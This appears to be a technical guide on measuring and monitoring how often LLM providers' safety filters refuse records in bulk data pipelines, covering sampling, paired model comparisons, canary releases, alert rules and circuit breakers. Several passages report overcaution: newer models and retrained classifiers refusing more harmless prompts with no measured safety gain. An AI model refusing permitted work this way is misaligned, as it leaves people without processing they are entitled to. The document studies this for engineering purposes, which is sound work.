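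That formula assumes equal variance in every stratum, but the variance is tiny where refusals are rare, because nearly every score is zero. Kalton and colleagues note that when variances differ, the best sampling rate for each stratum is proportional to its standard deviation. If the true rate for ordinary reports were 0.05%, the best sample for estimating the overall rate would contain about 12% overdose reports, compared with 1% in the stream. Some over-sampling of sensitive strata can therefore improve the overall estimate too.

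The operator may not know which strata are sensitive. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, developed a way to search for them, using school maths problems. They made about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, about 82% of a model's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their program tests a sample, shifts the next sample towards the values that produced errors, and repeats this ten times. It then weights each result by how often that version would appear in ordinary sampling, divided by how often the program chose it.

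In most settings, the method needed less than half as many requests as random sampling for the same precision. The largest reduction was 156-fold, for a Gemini model with each answer decided by a majority of sixteen attempts. With a majority of four, the reduction for the same model and problem was only 6%, because random errors hid the pattern. The tests covered wrong answers from small models, so the reduction for refusals is unknown. The method should work well for a filter that reacts to a few topics, but badly for refusals that vary from run to run.

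Kim and colleagues always drew between 10% and 50% of their sample from the ordinary distribution. An operator should do the same, because a search guided by early refusals can miss a stratum that happened to produce none in the first round. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) also uses earlier results to choose its next prompts, and balances testing known problems against exploring less-tested prompts.

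### What to report

The operator can replace the single average with the refusal rate for each template, the strata with the highest rates, the chance that a new template fails, and the probability that a run loses more than a stated share of its records. The following table gives these results for the Västmanland template, using the stratified test, the earlier test of 50 templates and a further assumption of 90 nightly runs.

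| Quantity | Unit | Refusals or failures | Estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate for this template, reweighted | Report | 102 of 2,000 | 0.23% | About 0.7% |
| Worst stratum: overdoses | Report | 90 of 600 | 15% | 18% |
| Second-worst stratum: self-harm and violence | Report | 12 of 600 | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| All other reports | Report | 0 of 800 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Wholesale refusal of a new template | Template | 0 of 50 | 0% | 6% |
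| Nightly run that loses more than 10% of its reports | Run | 0 of 90 | 0% | 3.3% |

More than half of the 0.7% in the first row comes from ordinary reports, even though the operator saw no refusals among them. They make up 95% of the stream, so even a small possible refusal rate adds a lot to the total. The 0.7% is also a little too cautious, because it is the sum of the strata's separate upper limits, weighted by their shares of the stream. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining such limits makes the result increasingly conservative.

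An operator with many strata should retest the worst ones on new records before reporting them, to remove the bias that comes from picking the highest observed rates. If 40 strata all had a true refusal rate of 1% and the operator tested 100 records from each, the worst would typically show 3% or 4% by chance.

In the last row, losing more than 10% of a nightly run means losing at least four of about 36 reports. This row needs the most care because its 3.3% limit treats the 90 nights as independent, and they may all have used the same version of the provider's filter. If they did, they show how the pipeline behaves under that version but provide almost no evidence about the next one. A promise about future runs therefore depends on how many filter and model releases the pipeline has been through.

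Kaur recommends publishing the exact counts, the unit, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation and an interval that allows for clustering. Miller adds the number of clusters. Including these takes almost no effort, but Kaur reviewed nine public documents on the safety of leading models and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

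## Testing a template before release and after every change

A measured refusal rate applies to one template, sent to one model through one version of the provider's filter. If any of these changes, the rate may change too, and the operator has to test again. The operator makes some of these changes and the provider makes others, sometimes without notice.

### What counts as a change

| What changes | Example | Does the operator control it? |
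|---|---|---|
| Template | A new field in the output format | Yes |
| Model version | Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Opus 5 | Yes, until the provider retires the old version |
| Provider's filter | A retrained biology classifier | No |
| Fallback routing | Refused requests go to a different model | Only if the operator names the fallback models |
| Input mix | A poison centre joins the reporting system | Partly |
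| Serving setup | Batch jobs instead of single requests | Partly: the operator picks the platform, but the provider runs it |

A new model can have new filters. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5 doesn't fall back on biology questions, but Opus 5.5 has biology filters similar to Fable 5's. A toxicology laboratory that changed only the model's name could lose many of its records.

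The last test before release should use the same platform and request mode as the real run, because a fallback setting that works in one may not work in another. Suppose an operator tests a template with single requests and has Anthropic pass refused ones to a fallback model, so that every record gets an answer. If the real run is a batch job, Anthropic returns an error for every request that contains the fallback setting. Inspect, a testing tool described in UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, instead drops the setting with a warning in batch mode and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, so the refusals reappear.

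*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning model versions, which lets the operator decide when to upgrade. The filter in front of a pinned model can still change. *RefusalBench* found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and attributes the high refusal rate more to the route through Anthropic's service than to the models.

### Claude Fable 5 from June to August 2026

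An operator who sent an unchanged template to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 would have encountered several different sets of rules within 59 days.

| Date | What Anthropic did | Effect on an unchanged template |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and a hidden restriction on AI development | Refusals of most biology records |
| By 11 June | Announced that it would make the hidden restriction visible | Refusals in place of deliberately weakened answers |
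| 12 June | Suspended the model for all users after the US government imposed export controls | No answers at all |
| 1 July | Restored access with a new cybersecurity classifier | More refusals of harmless coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Retrained the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the July change. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests, but gave no figure for the increase. A template for sorting software bug reports might have passed every test on 10 June and failed in July. Operators should also retest templates they have given up on, because one for medical questions might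 have failed in June and passed in August.

An Anthropic spokesperson had warned in June that users might see more false positives "as we refine these classifiers to respond to new threats" (Fortune, 2026).

The model that answered blocked requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 at the July relaunch to Opus 5 by Anthropic's August update. In June, API customers had to name their own fallback model. They can now choose a default instead, which Anthropic sets for each policy area and may change. If it does, the answers in a table can change even when the number of refusals stays the same.

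Google has also changed its filters while customers were using them. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a new configuration overloaded the safety filtering service behind all Gemini models. For almost two hours, customers received the error codes 429 and 503, which normally indicate too many requests or an unavailable server. A count of refusals would have shown nothing unusual, and switching to another Gemini model would not have helped.

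Evidence that Google has tightened its filters without notice is weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints about an update in late August, mostly from users of the consumer app. The article is anonymous and gives two different dates for one of its main sources, one of which is later than the article's own publication date.

The evidence on OpenAI comes from outside tests of its models, which don't isolate the filter. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more.

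### Why a new model needs its own test

Whether a new model will refuse more or less often than its predecessor is hard to predict, even within one family of models. Scarso and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 answered a question on Anthropic's website that Opus 4.1 had refused every time. In *RefusalBench*'s biology tests, moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 added 23 refusals and removed none.

A model upgrade can improve average performance and still cause new failures. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign, such as the new model's low confidence, that worked across tasks to identify the individual items an upgrade breaks. The operator therefore has to run the records through the new model to find out which ones fail.

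A model upgrade can also matter more than a rewritten template. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude models acted as peer reviewers for the same research papers. Changes to the instructions and client software shifted a given model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 stayed between 43 and 79 points. These were verdicts rather than refusals, but an operator who retests after every rewording and not after an upgrade is skipping the more important test.

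### A fixed set of test records

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen regression set, which is a small, fixed collection of important cases and past failures. The operator runs it whenever the model, the template or the source documents change. For the Västmanland reports, the set might contain 200 each of neutral records, ordinary reports, overdose reports, and reports of self-harm or violence.

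As in the earlier template tests, refusals of neutral records point to the template or an outside cause. Ordinary reports show whether most of the stream will be processed without refusal, and sensitive reports reveal problems in small strata. All 800 records should be ones the provider's rules permit. Records the provider intends to refuse belong in a separate set, because they would fail under any template.

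The operator should also know the right answer for each record in the test set. Keeping the set fixed makes results from different months comparable, but the incoming records may change. Comparing the set with a fresh sample each month, stored separately, shows whether it still resembles them.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose setting a separate pass mark for each category of risk and holding back an update if any category fails. They tried this with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login functions mostly kept working when the model changed, but tasks with a fixed output format often broke. An older model filled in the missing data in one prompt, while three newer models returned an empty result because of security concerns, a difference that a single average could have hidden.

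In the same trial, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the team took as a sign of an unannounced change at Anthropic. But identical prompts also gave varying results within a session, so the failure could have been due to chance. The team set its pass thresholds by intuition and says that how to choose them is an open problem.

### Comparing old and new on the same records

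Suppose the operator wants to move the Västmanland template from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. They send all 800 records to both models in mixed order within the same hour, with fallback switched off so that it can't hide refusals.

| | Opus 5.5 answers | Opus 5.5 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 answers | 766 | 18 |
| Opus 5 refuses | 6 | 10 |

Both models received the same 800 records, and refusals rose from 16 (2.0%) to 28 (3.5%). If these were two separate samples of 800, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Here, 776 records had the same outcome with both models, so only the other 24 provide evidence about which model refuses more.

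McNemar's test uses only those 24. If the two models were equally likely to refuse, each changed record would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is

*p* = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ = 2 × 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.023

where C(24,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* records out of 24. With more changed records, a simpler formula is accurate enough. If *b* is the number of new refusals and *c* the number that disappeared, the operator calculates (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). A result above 3.84 corresponds to *p* below 0.05. Here it is 144 / 24 = 6.

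The next step is to divide the changes by stratum.

| Records | New refusals | Refusals that disappeared | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 neutral | 0 | 0 | No changes to test |
| 200 ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 overdoses | 16 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| 200 self-harm or violence | 1 | 4 | 0.38 |

Upgrading to Opus 5.5 would raise the refusal rate for overdose reports by 7.5 percentage points, or about ten more refusals a year among the region's 130 reports. Because overdoses make up only 1% of the stream, the overall refusal rate would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. The upgrade would therefore pass a test of the overall refusal rate but fail a separate test for overdose reports.

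*RefusalBench* used the same test on successive Opus models. It ran each of its 141 prompts five times per model and kept the most common outcome, which reduces the effect of random variation. With 23 new refusals and no reversals, the exact formula gives a probability of about one in four million. The paper also found that Opus 4.7 had become worse at distinguishing harmless from risky prompts and caught no more of the risky ones, so the extra refusals brought no measured gain in safety.

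McNemar's test allows for records that change by chance, provided that they are equally likely to change in either direction. Sending the set through the old model twice shows how many such changes to expect. The test has little power when few records change. For example, five new refusals and no reversals give *p* = 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The operator should therefore read every new refusal in a sensitive stratum, whatever the *p* value.

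### Testing what the pipeline does with a refusal

A template may produce no refusals during testing, which leaves the code that handles them untested. In September 2025, Anthropic documented a string that triggers a classifier refusal. An operator can put this string in place of a record and check that the pipeline counts the refusal and doesn't enter a blank or a "No" in the downstream table.

The November 2026 version of Anthropic's page no longer mentions the string, so the operator should confirm that it still works. If the model answers, the test hasn't checked whether the code handles a refusal correctly.

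Saved replies are a more dependable test than the documented string. The operator feeds the code a classifier refusal with no content, one with a fragment of an answer, one without a policy area, an apology in ordinary text and an HTTP 400 error. The documented string might produce only the first of these. The operator has to update the saved replies when the provider changes its format, so it is worth keeping both tests while the string works.

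### Two failures that reached everyone at once

Software companies often release a change to a small share of users before the rest. Two large outages happened when part of a release skipped this step.

CrowdStrike makes a security program, called a sensor, that runs on customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new sensor versions in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The company did not stage the detection rules it sent to running sensors.

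In February 2024, a new version of CrowdStrike's sensor introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. A stress test in March and four rules released in March and April caused no problems. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the test cases and the early rules accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in that field. When sensors tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and ten days later about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again.

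A canary test on a few machines would probably have revealed this fault within minutes, because machines crashed as soon as their sensors used the new rule. CrowdStrike has since added canary tests and waiting periods between rollout stages, and gives customers more control over when they receive rules.

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 shows that releasing a change in stages can also fail to catch a fault. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report. On 29 May, Google added code to the system that checks customers' permissions and usage limits, and released it region by region. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed yet. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields was inserted. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking system crashed in every region.

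Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. In one large region, servers overloaded a database as they restarted, and recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of the status updates, records that some AI models on Google's platform did not fully recover until that evening.

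In both cases, earlier tests had passed because they never used the faulty part. Similarly, a template that has processed only neutral records hasn't been tested on those that might trigger refusals. Google's outage also resembles a filter update, which the provider may later apply to all traffic at once even if the operator released the template gradually. These are the companies' own accounts of two failures, so they can't show how often staging prevents one.

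The comparison fails in three ways. A crash is obvious, whereas a canary full of refusals looks healthy unless the pipeline counts them. CrowdStrike's faulty rule crashed nearly any machine that used it, while refusals may affect only one record in a thousand, so a small canary can easily miss them. Finally, CrowdStrike and Google could withdraw their own changes, but a pipeline operator can't withdraw a provider's filter.

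### Choosing the canary

The usual canary is a random share of traffic, which catches a template-wide refusal almost immediately but works badly for small strata. If Västmanland sent a random 10% of its reports through a new template, the canary would contain three or four reports a night. The operator would need 83 nights for a 95% chance of including at least one overdose report. If the new template caused refusals for 15% of overdose reports, the operator would need about 550 nights for the same chance of seeing one of those refusals.

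Larger pipelines have the same problem with rarer records. A 1% canary on a million records contains 10,000 records, but if only 100 of the million belong to some stratum, the canary has a 37% chance of including none of them.

The operator can instead set a quota for each sensitive stratum and fill it with past records. For example, the last 100 overdose reports could go through the new template while the downstream table keeps the old answers. A random sample of current traffic is still useful, because it may contain a kind of record that nobody thought to list.

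### Expanding and rolling back

After the canary, the operator can raise the new template's share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%. Each stage should last long enough to cover the normal cycle of inputs, such as a week if some clinics report only on certain days. The operator should hold each batch until the previous batch's results have passed their checks.

Some problems appear only at higher volumes. When a fallback model reaches its limit on requests, Anthropic returns the original refusal. A fallback model that handles all the refusals from 1% of the traffic may reach that limit at 50%, even if the refusal rate hasn't changed.

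Rolling back a template means restoring the old text, removing the new answers from the downstream table and reprocessing those records. This is possible only if the pipeline stores the template version and model name with every answer. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that returning to an older model can break more individual judgements than the upgrade did, so an operator should run the regression set on the old model before relying on it.

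If a filter changes, the operator needs somewhere else to send records, such as a tested second model. Rehearsing the switch during a canary shows how long it takes and whether staff have the passwords they need. The rehearsal should include resending a realistic number of records, because many repeated requests at once can overload the service, as Google's restarting servers did.

### When to repeat the tests

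After a template passes its tests, the provider can change its filter without announcing it, so the operator needs to test the template regularly as well as after known changes.

| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Before each bulk run | 40 fixed records, ten from each of the four groups |
| Every week | The full regression set, compared with the previous week by McNemar's test |
| Before a change to the template, model, fallback or platform | The paired comparison, the refusal-handling test and a canary |
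| After the provider announces a filter change | All sensitive records, including those for templates that failed earlier |
| Every month | A fresh sample, to check whether the input mix has changed |
| Every three months | A rollback rehearsal |

Even if the next scheduled test is certain to catch a filter change, the change goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests on average. Suppose a new filter blocks a stratum that makes up 1% of a million daily records. On average, there would be about 150,000 refusals before a monthly test detected the change, 35,000 before a weekly test and 5,000 before a daily test.

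The 40-record check costs almost nothing, but it detects only large changes. Ten overdose reports would reveal a complete block on that stratum. If the refusal rate for overdoses rose from zero to 15%, however, there would be a 20% chance that all ten still got answers. In that case, the operator would have to rely on the weekly test or the results of the run to detect the change.

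## Monitoring a running pipeline and stopping it in time

A provider can change its filter minutes after a template has passed its 40-record check. Until the next test, only the run's own results can reveal the change. Suppose a pipeline steadily processes two million records a day, about 23 a second, and normally has a refusal rate of 0.2%. An operator who wants to catch a fault within minutes needs a program that counts refusals as they arrive, in groups small enough for the fault to show.

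### What to record for each request

| Field | What it helps the operator find out |
|---|---|
| Template version | Whether refusals began with a new template |
| Model requested and model that answered | Whether a fallback model wrote the answer |
| Refusal category | Which policy area the filter gave, if any |
| Stratum | Whether one kind of record accounts for the refusals |
| Attempt number | How many records had refusals, as opposed to how many requests |
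| Final state | Whether the record ended with an answer, a fallback answer, a refusal, an error or nothing |
| Time, platform and response time | Whether refusals began at a certain moment or on one route |

Each record's stratum, such as its clinic, customer or language, has to come from the record or its source. If the pipeline took the topic from the model's answer, refused records would have no topic and would all land in the same "unknown" group.

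If the log doesn't record the attempt number, retries distort the refusal rate. Suppose the model refuses 100 of 1,000 records and the pipeline retries each of them twice without success. The log then contains 300 refusals in 1,200 requests, a rate of 25%, although the model refused only 10% of the records.

To find out which model answered a request, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) recommends reading `usage.iterations`, the part of Anthropic's reply that lists every attempt. Statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback model answers instead. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user of OpenAI's Codex reports that the tool became slower one afternoon and its answers felt different. The user had to turn on detailed logs to find that GPT-5.2 was answering. Response time can be a clue, since OpenAI warns that API requests may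 take longer while an additional safety check runs.

The operator should also keep the raw replies for a while, especially if another company's software sits between the pipeline and the provider. CX_PROGRAMMER_AND_DESIGNER reports in *All Livekit Inference Gemini LLMs return "Completion_tokens=0" and stop responding* that a developer's voice product suddenly went silent in 2026 without any change to its code. The intermediary, LiveKit, passed on the token count, which was zero, but not the field in which Google gives a reason for blocking. The developer suspected a filter change but could not check this through LiveKit.

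### Refusals, fallback answers and the gap between them

Refusals by Anthropic's models don't appear in error rates, so Anthropic recommends an alert on the gap between the number of refusals and the number of fallback answers. In a normal hour, the example pipeline has about 167 refusals and, if fallback works, almost as many fallback answers. If a filter change raises refusals to 1,000 an hour but the fallback model's request limit allows only 400 answers, the gap grows to 600, the number of records left without an answer. When the fallback model was too overloaded to attempt a request, the `recommended_model` field contains the name of a model to call directly, so the operator can distinguish overload from a second refusal.

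The gap can stay small even when refusals rise sharply. If the fallback model could handle all 1,000 requests, it would write six times as many answers as usual while the gap stayed near zero. The operator therefore needs an alert on the refusal count too.

Two details of Anthropic's format can hide unanswered refusals. A `fallback_message` entry appears in the usage list when a fallback model ran, even if that model also refused, so the program has to check `stop_reason` before counting an answer. In conversations with several turns, Anthropic also sends later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns add fallback answers without adding refusals, so they could cancel out unanswered refusals elsewhere unless the program counts them separately.

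### Why the overall rate reacts too late

Suppose that one stratum makes up 1% of the stream, or 20,000 records a day, and that its refusal rate jumps from 0.2% to 100%. The overall rate becomes

0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.2%

An alarm set at 2% would never go off, even if the stratum stayed blocked for a year.

An alarm that triggers after three refusals in a row within the stratum would detect the same fault in about 13 seconds, because a record arrives there every 4.3 seconds. If refusals were independent, the chance of three given records in a row all being refused in normal operation would be 0.002³, or eight in a billion. At 20,000 records a day, the operator would get a false alarm about once in 17 years. With 100 strata of this size, there would be a false alarm about every two months.

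Real refusals cluster, because customers upload files of similar records and several reports may describe the same event. Suppose that after one refusal, the next record in the stratum has a 20% chance of being refused. The stratum still has 40 refusals a day, but they now form about 32 runs, and 4% of those runs (20% × 20%) reach three refusals. That gives 1.3 false alarms a day in one stratum and about 130 in all 100 strata, so staff would soon ignore them.

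Waiting for ten refusals in a row solves most of the problem. It takes 43 seconds and loses seven more records, and with the same clustering it would produce a false alarm in one of the 100 strata about once in 600 days. The operator can estimate the clustering from past logs as the share of refusals that directly follow another refusal in the same stratum. However, the rule is slow to detect a filter that refuses only part of a stratum. If the filter refuses half the records, ten refusals in a row take about two and a half hours to occur on average.

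### Faults that providers' own monitoring missed

Providers' averages have the same problem. OpenAI's status page notice *Some users may encounter issues with GPT-5.4-C model in Codex* (2026) warns that availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and error types, and that availability may differ for individual customers.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes Anthropic's worst documented case, in which three faults in the company's systems degraded Claude's answers. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

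The share of misrouted requests varied widely by platform. It never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, where an operator running a pipeline would have seen nothing. On Anthropic's own service, an operator could have had an hour in which one request in six was misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and their follow-up messages then tended to go to the same wrong server.

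Two more faults began in late August. One put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's explanation: "Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates." Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it find the faults. It has since started running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

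Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in its programming tool. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. One bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past code reviews and automated tests, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause. This time the API did not change, so pipelines that called the models directly were not affected.

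OpenAI's Codex team also investigated complaints that its main product metrics did not support. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large fault but several small ones, including slightly worse results on some older hardware. Another bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence and affected less than 0.25% of sessions. In a stream of two million records a day, 0.25% would be 5,000 records.

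All these faults lowered the quality of answers, which is harder to measure than refusals because a refusal usually leaves a status code that a program can count. But a provider that averages over all its customers is no more likely to notice a refused stratum in one customer's pipeline than it was to notice these faults. The pipeline's operator is better placed to notice, because the operator knows which records belong together and is allowed to read them.

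### Comparing alert rules

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as 5% refusals in a stratum over the past hour. It catches a total block in about three minutes and misses anything that stays under the limit. Many monitoring programs can also require the rate to stay above the limit for a set time before they raise an alarm. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from its handbook on running reliable services, advises against this because a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten would never set off an alarm that has to wait ten minutes.

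A control chart adapts the limit to the usual variation. The operator plots the number of refusals each day and investigates any day above

upper limit = expected refusals + 3 × *f* × √(expected refusals)

If refusals are independent, *f* is 1, and with 40 expected refusals the limit is 59. The operator can check for independence using past daily counts. If their standard deviation is twice what independence predicts, *f* is 2 and the limit becomes 78. Keeping the limit at 59 would then produce a false alarm on about 7% of days in each stratum, or about seven a day across 100 strata. The adjusted limit would produce about one a week. The chart is slow, because a daily count can't reveal a total block until the day's 20,000 records have been lost. An hourly chart would have fewer than two expected refusals per point, too few for this formula.

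A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up excesses that are each too small to exceed a daily limit. For this stratum, the program can keep a score that rises by 1 with each refusal and falls by 0.0025 with each record, but never below zero. At the normal 40 refusals a day, the score tends to fall by 10 a day and stays near zero. At 60 a day, it tends to rise by 10. If the alarm is set at 55 and the counts vary twice as much as independence predicts, each stratum will produce a false alarm about once every two years. The operator must choose in advance how small a rise is worth detecting, and correct the score if the normal rate changes for a legitimate reason.

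Burn-rate alerts are based on a target. If the operator aims to get answers for 99.5% of records over 30 days, 0.5% may fail, and the burn rate is the current failure rate divided by 0.5%. A burn rate of 1 sustained for all 30 days uses up exactly the allowance. Google suggests waking an engineer if the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes, or 6 over both six hours and 30 minutes. For slower losses, it suggests creating a task for the next working day, for example when the burn rate exceeds 1 over both three days and six hours. Checking the shorter period as well lets the alert stop soon after the fault ends.

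These alerts work poorly when applied to the whole stream. The blocked stratum raises the overall failure rate to 1.2%, a burn rate of 2.4, which is too low to page anyone. The alerts create a task after about 22 hours, when the stratum has lost about 18,000 records. Google similarly warns that when small services are combined for monitoring, one can fail completely without counting as a significant event.

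The table applies each rule to the one stratum, with the settings above.

| Rule | Refusals rise from 0.2% to 100% | Rise to 1% | Rise to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten refusals in a row | 43 seconds | Practically never | Practically never |
| Fixed limit of 5% over an hour | 3 minutes | Practically never | Practically never |
| Daily control chart, *f* = 2 | End of the day | End of the day | About 8 days |
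| CUSUM | 4 minutes | 9 hours | About 5 days |
| Burn rate, target 99.5% | 4 minutes | 27 hours, as a task | Never, because the target is still met |

No rule is best in every column. Combining the ten-in-a-row rule with a CUSUM covers sudden blocks and slow rises, and burn-rate alerts help the operator decide whom to wake. Burn-rate settings need care in strata with a low target. If the operator accepts 10% refusals in a sensitive stratum, a burn rate of 14.4 would require a failure rate of 144%, so the most urgent alert could never go off.

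None of this arithmetic works for a very small pipeline. With 36 reports a night, a 99.5% target would allow Västmanland about five refusals a month, so a single refusal would use nearly a fifth of the allowance. At that volume, it is better for a person to read every refused report than to rely on a chart.

### Sending known records during the run

When refusals rise, either the provider's system has changed or the data has. The operator can tell which by mixing in records that the template has always handled successfully and checking whether refusals rise among them too. Sending ten of these records every ten minutes would add 1,440 requests a day, or 0.07% of the traffic.

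| Refusals in the live stream | Known records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Refused | The filter, the model or the route to it has changed |
| Rising | Answered | The incoming data has changed, or the known records don't cover the affected topic |
| Steady | Refused | A filter has changed for a kind of record that isn't arriving at the moment |

Only records that got an answer in all ten runs of an earlier repeat test are suitable, because a borderline record would raise false alarms. Sending the same ten each time could miss a new filter, because refusals depend mostly on a record's content, and ten records that pass under the new filter once will probably keep passing. Rotating through a pool of 200 covers all of them every 3 hours and 20 minutes.

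The pipeline must process known records the same way as real ones. In the Claude Code case, an internal experiment and an unrelated display change at first kept Anthropic's engineers from reproducing the idle-session bug. During its investigation, OpenAI moved all its staff to the same set-up as outside customers. In a batch job, the operator can put some known records into every batch. The operator should exclude their results from the pipeline's refusal rate, since Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide the failures of real ones.

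If each known record has a correct answer on file, the program can detect worse answers as well as refusals, but it may miss a small decline. A routing error in August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests, which would have included 11 or 12 of the 1,440 daily known records on average. If Claude had recovered from most of those mistakes, perhaps one wrong answer a day would have remained, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

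Public complaints about blocked prompts are hard to interpret without a record of earlier results on the same account. In *Increasing 'PROHIBITED_CONTENT' Errors with gemini-2.5-pro Model*, a Gemini user, pfc, reported that Google had blocked the single word "Slm", a Turkish abbreviation for "hello". The person who replied tried it and got a normal answer. Without such a record, nobody could tell whether the filter had changed between the two attempts.

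Sending the same prompt to the model by a second route can narrow down the cause further. In *AI by Zapier Content Moderation Error Issue*, gwinig (2025) reported that the automation service Zapier began rejecting every prompt they had set up for personal injury cases in September 2025, with both ChatGPT and Gemini models. The same prompt worked when gwinig sent it through a separate Gemini step, which suggests that a check in Zapier's own AI step caused the rejections, though nobody in the thread confirmed this.

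### The circuit breaker

Somebody still has to read an alert, and at 23 records a second, a template-wide refusal produces nearly 1,400 refusals a minute. A circuit breaker is a rule that stops requests automatically. It should stop no more requests than the evidence justifies, because work in the healthy strata also has deadlines.

| What happens | What the breaker stops |
|---|---|
| Ten refusals in a row in one stratum | That stratum in that template |
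| Five strata trip within ten minutes, or several neutral known records meet refusals | The whole template |
| An error that can mean a temporary loss of access to certain models, such as OpenAI's "cyber_policy" | Every template that uses those models |

The stopped records wait in a queue while the rest of the pipeline keeps running. Pausing one stratum by mistake only delays its records, so the rule for pausing a stratum can be sensitive. Stopping a whole template should require stronger evidence.

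The number of refusals before the breaker acts is

refusals = refusals needed to trip it + records sent while waiting for answers

If an answer takes 20 seconds, a blocked stratum produces about 15 refusals, because five more requests are already in progress when the tenth refusal trips the breaker. For a template-wide refusal, a similar rule of ten in a row over the whole stream would trip almost immediately, but about 460 requests would already be in progress. The rule should run inside the pipeline's own code, because waiting for a dashboard that updates once a minute could let through another 1,400 requests.

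Batch jobs make the breaker less effective because the operator sees no results until a batch has finished. An operator who submits all two million records at once as 20 batches can lose the day's work before seeing any refusals. It is safer to start with a batch of 1,000 records, then send 10,000, and only then send full batches, with no more than two or three running at the same time. The first batch would contain about ten records from a 1% stratum. The acceptable loss depends on how many records the operator could reprocess before the table is due.

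After tripping, the breaker can send a few known test records and a few of the waiting ones every ten minutes. If a brief server error tripped it, it can restart automatically once those records succeed, but if refusals did, a person should decide. The engineer on duty can restart a stratum when the test records get answers again and the engineer can see from the log what changed. Only whoever is responsible for the downstream table should raise the limit or declare a group of refusals correct, and only after reading some of the refused records, because otherwise the easiest way to meet a deadline is to switch off the breaker.

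Correct refusals need separate treatment. Suppose a toxicology stratum of the same size has a normal refusal rate of 60% because the provider intends to block much of it. Even if those refusals are independent, ten in a row would occur about every half hour, and the breaker would keep stopping a stratum in which nothing had changed. Sending the restricted records elsewhere before they reach the model prevents most of these unnecessary stops. For the remaining records, the breaker should compare the refusal rate with the stratum's history and raise an alert for a sharp fall as well as a rise, because a fall may mean that the filter is down.

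## Recovering refused records: retries, other models and human review

When a circuit breaker stops a stratum, the records the pipeline hasn't sent only have to wait for the restart, but somebody has to decide what to do with the records the model refused. Refusals also occur when nothing is wrong. At a normal rate of 0.2%, a pipeline that processes two million records a day has 4,000 refusals a day.

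### Four questions, in order

| Question | What to check | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
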